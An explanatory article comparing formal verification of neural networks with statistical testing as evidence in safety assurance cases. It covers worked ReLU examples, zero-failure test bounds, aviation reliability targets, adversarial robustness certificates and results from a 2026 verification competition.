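# How much weight neural network verification deserves relative to testing in safety assurance

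## What do a proof and a test each establish about a neural network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the program does well on a body of examples. Networks recognise obstacles for cars and trains, help to read medical images and, in experimental systems, steer aircraft clear of each other. Nobody writes down the rules such a program follows, so engineers can't check them by reading the code. They can instead get evidence of safety from verification and statistical testing. Verification is a proof, by computation, that a trained network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. In statistical testing, engineers run the network on randomly sampled inputs and infer a bound on its failure probability, at a stated confidence.

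Both methods are older than today's neural networks. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) set out the statistical method for suppliers of the European Space Agency. Engineers had already applied it to the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Formal proof was established in hardware design and security protocols before researchers seriously applied it to networks in work such as *Reluplex* (2017), an algorithm used to prove several properties of networks meant to run on board aircraft. The field then grew fast, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) covered 202 papers, most of them from after 2017.

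Proofs and test results both serve as evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers, regulators and researchers disagree about how much weight each should get. Much of that disagreement comes from differences in what the two methods establish.

### The question a verifier answers

After training, a neural network's weights are fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, write the network as a function f: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ, which maps a list of n numbers (such as pixel values or sensor readings) to a list of m numbers (often one score per possible label, with the highest score determining the label chosen). Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a simple non-linear unit.

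The unit that matters most for verification is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. When its input u is at least zero, it outputs u and is called active. Otherwise, it outputs zero and is called inactive. If every unit were fixed as active or inactive, the whole network would be a linear function, and checking it would be routine. Verification is difficult because units can switch between the two states as the network's input changes.

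The verification problem then has a short statement. Given a set D of inputs and a property P, does P hold of f(x) for all x in D? Together D and P make up the specification. For a collision-avoidance network, D might contain every situation in which another aircraft approaches head-on from close by, and P might require that the network never advise "no action needed". A verifier can return any of three answers:

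- proved, meaning that P holds for every input in D;
- a counterexample, which is a particular input in D for which P fails, and which anyone can run to confirm the failure;
- unknown.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as true, and complete if it can prove every true property given enough time. Safety arguments need soundness, because a verifier that sometimes "proves" false properties doesn't provide proof. An incomplete verifier is just less useful, because it answers "unknown" in cases that a better tool or more computing time would settle.

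Much of the research has concentrated on local robustness. A network is locally robust at a given input if its answer stays the same for every input within a set distance of that one. Researchers study this property because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly to change the network's answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera image of a red traffic light in which changing one pixel to green makes the network classify the light as green. A method that guarantees local robustness usually outputs a radius, called a certificate, within which the network's answer cannot change. The certificate covers only a small ball of inputs around one image, and it does not establish that the network's answer for that image is correct.

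### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and one output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose the specification requires y ≤ 1.5 for every x in that interval. A person can quickly see that y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. A verifier has to prove that the specification holds using a procedure that would also work on a network nobody can understand by inspection.

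The procedure that takes the least compute is interval bounding, which pushes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1], so their sum y lies in [0, 2]. That bound is correct but too loose to help, because 2 is more than 1.5, and the verifier must return "unknown". The bound is loose because interval bounding ignores how the two units are related. They can't both be large at once, since the first reaches its maximum at x = 1 and the second at x = −1.

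The verifier can fix this by splitting the interval at x = 0 and bounding y on each half separately. On [0, 1] the second unit is inactive and contributes zero, so y ≤ 1. On [−1, 0] the first unit contributes zero, so again y ≤ 1. The two halves cover every input, so the verifier has proved y ≤ 1, and therefore y ≤ 1.5, for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. A verifier needs only a sound bound on the output that satisfies the property, not the output's exact extreme value, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) explains in general form.

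Tighter bounds can sometimes make splitting unnecessary. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a standard refinement that replaces the flat range with a sloping line. If a unit's input h lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output never rises above the line u(h − l)/(u − l). Here l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel in the sum, which gives y ≤ 1 without splitting. The earlier result was "unknown" only because the bounds were too loose to show that the network satisfied the property.

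Now add a third unit:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(4000(x − 0.9995)).

The new unit stays inactive until x passes 0.9995, then rises steeply. At x = 1 it adds 2, so y = 3 and the property fails. Above 0.9995 the network's output is 4001x − 3998, which exceeds 1.5 once x is greater than about 0.99963. The output stays within the limit everywhere else in the interval.

As before, the verifier starts with interval bounds over the whole range, which give y ≤ 4, too loose to decide the property. It splits the range at 0. The left half passes with y ≤ 1, but the right half gives y ≤ 3, which is still "unknown", so the verifier splits again at 0.9995, where the third unit switches on. Below that point, y ≤ 0.9995. Above it, every unit is fixed as on or off, so the network is linear and reaches its maximum at x = 1, which the verifier returns as a counterexample. This method is complete: on any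 ReLU network, repeated bounding and splitting eventually gives an answer, provided the verifier solves each fully linear piece exactly. However, the number of pieces can double with every extra unit, and *Reluplex* notes that the problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time is poor.

A tester who draws x uniformly at random from [−1, 1] would find this fault harder to detect. The failing stretch is about 0.000375 long in an interval of length 2, so about 0.019% of draws land in it. The chance that 1,000 independent draws all miss it is (1 − 0.000187)¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 83%. The tester would need about 16,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

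### What a run of passes shows

The thousand passes still support a claim about a rate, and that claim happens to be true.

The failure rate here is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails on one input drawn from its operational profile. A demand is one occasion on which the system has to respond, and the operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs it meets in use. A network has no randomness of its own. Strigini and Littlewood attribute the randomness to the inputs, because a fault sits at fixed points in the input space and nobody knows which inputs the system will receive next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses the same set-up, with an unknown probability of failure on each demand.

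Call that probability p. If tests are independent draws from the profile, the chance of passing n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large, a long unbroken run is very unlikely. So ask which value of p would make the observed run a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so p ≈ 3/n. Any larger failure probability would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. That is the sense in which 3/n is a 95% upper bound. (The 95% describes how seldom the procedure misleads. To say that p itself has a 95% chance of lying below 3/n, an assessor must also state what they believed about p beforehand.)

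Statisticians also apply the rule outside software. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had recorded no complications in a new procedure, as a reminder that complications could still occur. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, give the exact form, n = ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − p) for confidence c, and apply it to networks that estimate the age of shoppers buying restricted goods. For 95% confidence that such a system correctly flags at least 95% of under-age shoppers, they use 60 under-age test faces, and for a target of 99.8% they need 1,500.

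The same formula gives the cost of more demanding targets.

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

The third row is realistic. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives 10⁻⁴ as a target from the assessment of the Sizewell B protection system, and reports that 99% confidence requires between 10⁴ and 10⁵ tests. The last row is much less realistic, because three billion tests would take 95 years at one test a second.

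After the three-unit network passes 1,000 tests, a tester can report with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.3%. The report is correct, since the true rate is 0.019%, but the network still violates its specification.

### What the bound assumes

The arithmetic behind the bound is reliable, but the bound also depends on several conditions, and a test can violate any of them without the violation appearing in its report.

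The draws have to come from the true operational profile. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a classifier that gets 95% of cats right and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another reverses the mix and measures 86%. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about 3 to 4, the figure is 90.7%, which neither tester measured. The small network's failure rate is far more sensitive to the input distribution. The same function fails on 0.019% of uniform draws from [−1, 1], but it would fail on more than a third of demands if x in service always lay between 0.999 and 1, and on none if x never rose above 0.9.

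The draws have to be independent as well. Thirty thousand frames from a car's camera would be enough to support a bound of 10⁻⁴ if they were independent, but at thirty frames a second they cover less than seventeen minutes of driving, probably on one road in one kind of weather. Strigini and Littlewood point out that successive inputs to a control system are strongly correlated, and advise that a whole stretch of operation may have to count as a single test.

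Testing also needs an oracle, which is a person or program that judges each result correctly. Checking that y ≤ 1.5 is trivial, but checking whether a network has identified a tumour requires an expert, and experts make mistakes. When testing reveals no failures, Strigini and Littlewood's correction for an imperfect oracle doubles the upper bound on the failure probability if the oracle catches only half of all failures.

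Finally, the system has to stay as it was. Engineers who retrain a network after a failed test have a new function, and the earlier passes belong to the old one. Subtler versions of this are easy to commit. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues choose the classifier's decision threshold after seeing the test results, at the point where every under-age face passes, and they acknowledge that this could make the reliability estimate too optimistic. A single failure needn't end the exercise if nobody alters the system, though it is expensive. By Strigini and Littlewood's calculation, showing a failure probability below 10⁻³ with 99% confidence takes 4,602 tests with no failures, or 6,635 with one. (Their method starts from a uniform prior belief about p, which explains the difference of one from the table.)

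### Testing that does not sample from use

Most testing in industry doesn't work this way. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes "operational testing", which draws inputs as they would arise in use, from "debug testing", which tries to provoke failures so that developers can remove them. Debug testing includes two practices that work quite differently on neural networks.

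One is testing by search, which researchers also call falsification. The tester uses knowledge of the network, or of where failures tend to occur, to look for inputs that break the property. This can be very efficient on the three-unit network. A tester who tries the ends of the range finds the failure at x = 1 immediately. So does a simple hill-climbing search that starts at x = 0.5 and keeps moving in whichever direction raises y. But if the same search starts at x = −0.5, it climbs the wrong way, stops at x = −1 with y = 1, and finds no failure. A counterexample found by search refutes the property as firmly as one found by a verifier, but a search that finds none neither proves the property nor gives a failure rate, because the inputs it tried weren't sampled from any particular distribution.

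Finding many faults is also weaker evidence of improved reliability than it may seem. Strigini and Littlewood cite field data on large software systems in which about 30% of the faults would each have caused a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. A tester could remove hundreds of these faults with little effect on the failure rate. Testing on inputs sampled from actual use tends to first find the faults that cause failures most often.

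The other practice, coverage testing, comes from conventional software engineering, where testers measure what share of a program's statements or branches their tests have executed. For networks the simplest counterpart is neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test has activated. According to Huang and colleagues, the reasoning behind such measures is that higher coverage exercises more of the network's behaviour and so leaves less room for undetected faults. Full neuron coverage can still miss a fault, as the small network shows. Tests at x = −0.5, 0.5 and 0.9996 activate all three units, so neuron coverage is 100%. The outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.3996, all within the limit, even though the property is false.

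Coverage did help testers decide where to look next, for example by revealing that the third unit had never switched on. But a coverage score does not convert into a failure probability, and Wiesbrock objects that criteria of this type check a network's structure without establishing that it is valid for its intended use. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, found that there are still no adequate measures of when a network has been tested enough. How testing compares with proof in a safety argument therefore depends heavily on the kind of testing, because only random sampling from the operational profile yields a number that bears directly on how often the system will fail.

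### Every input, or the inputs that occur

For the three-unit network, a verifier correctly finds that the property is false, and a statistical tester correctly finds that the failure rate is very probably below 0.3%. These findings are compatible because they concern different claims. A proof or counterexample settles whether a property holds for every input in a set, regardless of how often each one occurs. Testing supports a claim about the failure rate over the inputs that do occur, and that rate can be low however many inputs fail, as long as those inputs are rare.

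A proof over a set of inputs also does not, by itself, establish how often a system will fail in use. Suppose a system raises an alarm whenever y exceeds 1.5, and a verifier proves that its answer at x = 0.5 stays the same for any x within 0.4. The proof is sound and covers every x from 0.1 to 0.9, but under uniform draws that is only 40% of the inputs in use. Drawing a conclusion about failures in service requires knowing how much of the operational profile falls inside the proven set, which is the kind of statistical information the proof was supposed to make unnecessary. Some verifiers compute the proportion of a region on which a property holds, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang call quantitative verification. But they measure that proportion by volume, so it equals the failure-free rate only if every part of the region is equally likely in use.

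Researchers draw opposite conclusions. Wiesbrock argues that only statistics can evaluate a network, because a network draws statistical conclusions by design. On this view, individual counterexamples will always exist, and one error in 10,000 cases may be acceptable. Kwiatkowska and Zhang consider provable guarantees essential where a wrong decision can cause avoidable harm, and they recommend verification for safety-critical and security-critical settings despite the resources it requires. *Science of Safe AI* notes that worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain at scale and depend on assumptions about the environment, while probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events and fail when the inputs shift.

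Neither result shows whether the fault above x = 0.99963 matters. If x is a sensor reading that rarely approaches its maximum, and a large y only triggers a nuisance alarm, a failure rate of 0.019% may be acceptable. But if the sensor sticks at 1 when it breaks, or an attacker can choose x, the uniform profile was the wrong one and the tester's bound doesn't apply to the inputs that matter.

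## Why might a proof outweigh any number of tests?

In the three-unit example, the tester's bound was too coarse to rule out the fault, and it held only for one distribution of inputs. Advocates of verification see both weaknesses in testing generally. They argue that random tests miss rare failures, can't show that failures are as rare as aviation requires, don't protect against attackers, and stop being valid when conditions of use change. They also value what engineers learn while attempting a proof. Some of these arguments support proof directly, while others show only that testing is weak.

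### Failures that sampling misses

In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor became notorious for giving wrong answers to certain divisions. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the fault in the silicon to a mathematical mistake that left 16 entries out of the lookup table the chip used to divide. Five of these omissions could cause errors. Intel put the chance of a wrong result at 1 in 9 billion for randomly chosen numbers, according to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, so a tester who tried a million random divisions would have had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of finding the fault. A sound verifier could not have proved the divider correct for every pair of numbers while the fault was there, however rare the errors were.

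*What Use is Verified Software?* (Rushby, 2007) reports that static analysis found bugs in aircraft software that had already passed the testing for the highest level of US certification. Static analysis reasons automatically about every way a program could run. Rushby suspects that testers can overlook the same situations as developers, whereas static analysis doesn't depend on anyone thinking of them.

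But testing can still find a rare failure if the tests run fast enough. At a million divisions a second, a tester with a second, reliable divider to check the answers could try 27 billion divisions in seven and a half hours and have a 95% chance of hitting the Pentium fault, whereas nobody can run 27 billion landings. Rare faults may also do little harm. Intel estimated that an average user would meet the error once in 27,000 years and considered it "an extremely minor technical problem", although public criticism forced it to replace the chips at a cost of $475 million. The coverage argument is therefore strongest where a single failure would be catastrophic and realistic tests are slow.

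### Where the 10⁻⁹ target comes from

Commercial aviation fits that description. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires any catastrophic failure condition (one that would normally destroy the aircraft) to be "extremely improbable". Its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), puts this at a probability of around 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less.

The number goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that 10% of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them:

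10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, derives the same figure from a fleet's total flying hours. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft could fail in 100 potentially catastrophic ways, and the manufacturer expects none of these failures in the life of the fleet, each must have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

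The target is less extreme than it looks, because a system that just meets it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure across 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to a calculation cited in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Each aircraft also carries many such systems.

However, the FAA does not treat 10⁻⁹ as a goal for the accident rate, and it does not accept the number alone as proof of compliance if experience indicates that the failure can occur. Littlewood and Strigini note that the aviation requirement excluded software faults, an exemption they consider unreasonable where engineers quantify the other risks. Applying the figure to software would require evidence that the software meets it.

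### A test campaign of 114,000 years

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated what that would take. They considered a system that may fail with probability at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is

10 hours / 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours.

If a system fails on average once every 10¹⁰ hours, testers who run n copies in parallel should expect to wait 10¹⁰/n hours for the first failure. That is 1.14 million years with one copy, about 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli observe that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

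The 114,000-year figure is for a requirement ten times stricter than the FAA's, because it applies the 10⁻⁹ limit to ten hours of flight instead of one. The campaign is still impractical at 10⁻⁹ per hour, where the expected wait for a failure with ten copies is about 11,400 years. By the 3/n rule, a failure-free demonstration at 95% confidence takes three times as long.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an assessor should believe after a run without failures. For an assessor who starts with no view about the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will survive another t hours is

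t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. So a thousand failure-free hours justify even odds of surviving another thousand, and even odds of surviving 10⁹ hours require 10⁹ failure-free hours first. An assessor can justify better odds only by starting with a strong belief that the system is reliable. For example, an assessor who wants even odds of surviving a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in those odds before testing begins.

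Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and less than 0.001 after the sixth. A flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second for ten hours needs that chance to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued perfectly, developers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

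The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Confirming that joint failures are rare enough would take as long as testing the whole system.

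The barrier does depend on the kind of system. Butler and Finelli give the expected test time as

D = R × K × t / P,

where R is the time one test takes, K is the number of inputs the system handles per unit of time in service, t is the length of the mission and P is the allowed probability of failure. With R at a tenth of a second, a system that reads ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years. One that acts once a day needs 1.3 years, and one that acts once a month needs 16 days. Emergency systems that rarely have to act are thus much easier to test than flight controls.

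Faster computers also change the calculation. A small neural network can process a million inputs a second. At that speed, by the same formula, testing the ten-inputs-a-second system would take about 11 years, or four days on a thousand machines. The number of runs is then no longer the main obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that once long campaigns of simulated testing of any kind become practical, confidence depends more on whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. The simulated inputs must also match those in service, and at 10⁻⁹ nobody may be able to check that they match precisely enough.

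Rushby wrote in a 2009 paper that random testing is feasible for failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴. That is a reasonable guide for many systems, but it doesn't apply to every system. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed limit like this, and wrote that applying the same limit to all systems would be absurd.

### Whether a proof reaches 10⁻⁹

If engineers can't measure a failure rate this low, they can try to show that the relevant faults are absent. A correct proof that a network satisfies a property for every input in a set establishes that violations on that set have zero probability, which no finite number of tests can do. Johnson and Butler concluded in *Design for Validation* that life-critical computing requires "rigorous formal mathematical validation procedures".

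The weakness of testing doesn't by itself show that a proof outweighs any number of tests. The aviation target applies to a failure condition of an aircraft, such as losing the ability to land safely. A verifier proves something narrower, such as that one network never gives a certain output for a certain range of inputs. If the proof covers all but one in 10,000 of the demands the network meets in service, the network could still fail on every remaining demand. Without further evidence, the proof therefore supports a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴ per demand for that property. It provides no evidence about failures that don't violate the property.

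In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised two further difficulties with proofs. A proof can contain a mistake, whether a person or a program produced it, and an assessor who learns of the mistake still knows nothing about the true failure rate, which could be very low or very high. A proof also applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, and the real product may differ. They thought better techniques could greatly reduce the first problem but not remove the second. They accepted that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of none that qualified at the time.

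By 2011 they found that the tools and the experience of using them had improved. But nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without such a record, an assessor can't easily say how much to doubt a new proof.

Butler and Finelli's argument also applies to verification, because comparing formally verified systems with others at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would require the same impossible test campaign. They concluded that engineers must choose between formal verification and multiple software versions that vote by "extrapolation or nonexperimental reasoning". A proof can still be the best evidence available, but its advocates can't demonstrate at this level that verified systems fail less often. Rushby's 2009 paper partly addresses this problem by having the assessor estimate the probability that the software is perfect.

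Designers can also require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for British nuclear power under which an assessor could never assume a failure probability lower than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Designers who need a safer plant then have to add separate protection. They can also decide not to deploy a system whose requirements nobody can confirm. So the infeasibility of testing at 10⁻⁹ limits what testing can contribute without increasing what a particular proof contributes.

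### Attackers

A failure rate describes how often a network fails when inputs aren't chosen to exploit its weaknesses, but an attacker looks for those weaknesses. One of the misread traffic signs that Kwiatkowska and Zhang give as examples had a digit 3 that somebody had altered. Suppose a sign-reading network fails on one sign in a million in ordinary driving. An attacker who finds an alteration that reliably fools it can make the same change to every sign on a road, and the failure rate for cars on that road will be close to 1.

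Maliciously altered images are the clearest case in which a proof about all inputs can do something that no number of passed tests can. Even a small image can be altered in too many ways to test them all. If an image has 1,000 pixels, and an attacker may leave each one alone or make it one step lighter or darker, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible images, or about 10⁴⁷⁷. Testers can search for successful attacks as an attacker would, but if they find none, a better search might still succeed. A certificate rules out every successful attack within its radius, including alterations that nobody has thought of yet.

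The proof covers only inputs in the set, though, and attackers can use inputs outside it. A certificate that allows a slight change to every pixel will not usually cover a strip of tape that changes a few pixels completely, and it will not cover a photograph of the same sign from a different angle. Many systems also have inputs that no attacker can control, and for those the average failure rate is still what matters.

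### When conditions of use change

Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

A proof doesn't have this weakness as long as the inputs stay within the set it covers. In the three-unit network, the third unit never switches on when x is between −1 and 0.9, so a verifier can prove that y stays below 1.5 throughout that interval. The result holds whether x is usually near zero or usually near 0.9. Similarly, a proof for an aircraft system that covers every angle of approach would still hold if a new flight route made approaches from behind ten times more common.

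However, many changes in use bring new kinds of input. If a replacement sensor sends the small network a reading of 0.9997, the network violates the limit, and the proof doesn't cover that value. Smaller shifts also matter. If the share of demands inside the proved set falls from 99% to 90%, ten times as many demands have no guarantee.

Engineers can reduce this risk by checking that each input belongs to the verified set before they rely on the network's answer. This is easy when the set is a range of distances and speeds. It is much harder when the set is supposed to contain "all images of pedestrians", because no simple test decides whether a new image belongs. Independence from the operational profile is therefore a greater advantage for networks with a few physical inputs than for networks that process images.

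### What engineers learn from attempting a proof

Verification can be useful even when it fails to prove a property, because a counterexample gives engineers a specific input to study. Rushby (2007) compares a violation of even a minor property, such as never dividing by zero, to a canary in a mine, since it can reveal a situation the developers overlooked. If testing missed the violation, the testing probably wasn't thorough enough.

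Writing the specification can help before any tool runs. Rushby argues that people are good at stating how parts of a system work and what should or shouldn't happen, but bad at imagining what those statements imply together. One experienced software architect told him that projects gather requirements twice, at the beginning and again when the first attempt to combine the components shows how much everyone missed. Formal tools can calculate some of what the statements imply early, when changes are cheaper.

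These are good reasons to use verification tools, but they don't show how much a completed proof should count in an assurance case. Testers also search for counterexamples, and they too need a clear statement of correct behaviour to judge results. Rushby himself finds it "less obvious" what value to attach when a tool verifies a weak property. A counterexample may also be less helpful for a network than for ordinary software, where it can lead a programmer to the faulty line. With a network, engineers often have to retrain and start checking again.

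### The demand for exhaustive verification

Some researchers treat proof as a condition of using a network at all. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, studied networks that could replace the lookup tables in a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks reduce about two gigabytes of tables to five megabytes. The researchers write in the abstract that such networks cannot be certified for use on aircraft unless engineers can exhaustively verify that the networks are safe.

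The system's original tables hold scores for 120 million combinations of conditions, and when the aircraft's situation falls between them, the system uses the nearest one. A program can therefore check every entry. Engineers who replace the tables with a network can no longer check everything this way, because the network computes a new answer for every situation in between. Verification is the only method that could restore a complete check.

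Manzanas Lopez and colleagues did not meet that standard themselves. They analysed ten selected encounters between two aircraft, with some uncertainty about position. In one, where the other aircraft approaches from behind, the computer ran out of memory when position was uncertain in both horizontal directions, so they varied only one. They presented the work as evidence that this kind of analysis is becoming feasible, not as exhaustive verification.

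The demand also goes further than the FAA's general guidance for aircraft systems. Where exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical, that guidance lets manufacturers rely on development assurance, a disciplined process for setting requirements and checking that the design meets them. Such a process may not work for a program that nobody wrote line by line. But anyone who holds these networks to the exhaustive standard should conclude from the ten encounters that the networks are not yet ready for use in aircraft.

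## How large a network can be verified, and at what cost?

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran out of computer memory while tracking repeated decisions by networks of only 300 units each, yet verifiers have since proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The number of units that the input set leaves undecided matters more than size.

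### Why the worst case is hard

A ReLU unit is undecided if some inputs in the set make it active and others make it inactive. A verifier may then have to consider both cases. Twenty undecided units allow about a million combinations of cases, and 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these combinations are impossible, but the verifier has to work out which ones.

*Reluplex* established that the general verification problem is NP-complete. The proof links verification to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. For example, if 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, so the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network that starts from 1 and subtracts one such unit for every clause in the formula can output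 1 only if all the clauses hold. (A few more units detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1.) Proving that the output never reaches 1 therefore proves that no assignment satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would solve every satisfiability problem quickly, and no known algorithm does that.

NP-completeness limits what a verifier can guarantee in general, but particular networks may still be easy to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on an annual contest in which research teams run their verifiers on the same problems. One set consists of 100 logical formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks in this way, and four of the 13 tools solved all of them.

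When the number of cases actually doubles with each undecided unit, extra computing power helps very little. A machine that checks a million cases a second would take about a second for 20 undecided units but nearly 13 days for 40. With ten times the computing power, it could handle only about three more units in the same time.

### How current verifiers work

The best tools try to avoid checking most of the cases. α,β-CROWN, the winner in both 2025 and 2026, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. A team led from the University of Illinois maintains it.

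Bound propagation first finds the range of each unit's input over the whole input set. If the range stays on one side of zero, the unit is decided and the tool can treat it as exactly linear. The tool bounds each undecided unit's output from above with the sloping line from the earlier example and from below with a second line. It then works backwards from the network's output, substituting lines for units layer by layer, until it has a single linear expression in the original inputs that never exceeds the true output. Minimizing that expression over a box of inputs requires no search, because each input can be set to whichever end of its range makes the expression smaller.

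The range of a unit's input fixes the upper line. The lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1, and the choice matters. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the property requires that

y = ReLU(x) − x/2

is never negative. Since ReLU(x) ≥ αx, the tool knows that y ≥ (α − ½)x. With α = 0 or α = 1, the lowest value of that bound is −0.5, which proves nothing. With α = ½ the bound is zero, and the proof is complete without any splitting. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes for all the undecided units together, using gradient ascent, a close relative of the method that trains networks.

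If the bound is still too loose, the tool branches by picking an undecided unit and creating two problems, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. Each has at least one fewer undecided unit, and the extra condition often tightens the bounds elsewhere. (The β in the tool's name refers to how it builds these conditions into the bound calculation.) A graphics processor (GPU) bounds many of these problems at once, and the tool discards each one as soon as its bound satisfies the property. If it discards them all, it has proved the property. It may instead find a counterexample, or run out of time and answer "unknown".

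Splitting makes a large difference to how many properties a verifier can prove. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in 2026, searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It proved 54 properties on the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, while α,β-CROWN, which does split, proved 139.

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. When researchers first verified their properties, run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them.

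### What the 2026 competition settled

The main track of the 2026 competition contained 3,373 problems in 24 sets. Most tools ran on a rented machine with one GPU. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds for the small sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image classifier. The tool α,β-CROWN proved the property in 1,982 problems (59%) and refuted it in 1,182 (35%). It gave no correct answer in the other 209 (6%).

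The results for seven of the sets show how uneven its success was.

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
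| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | about 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall 6% would be a bad estimate of how often a verifier will fail on a manufacturer's network. Almost a third of the problems involved sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved them all. Without them, the unresolved share is 9%. But the researchers who proposed the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems made the contest harder by removing cases that simple bound propagation could already prove.

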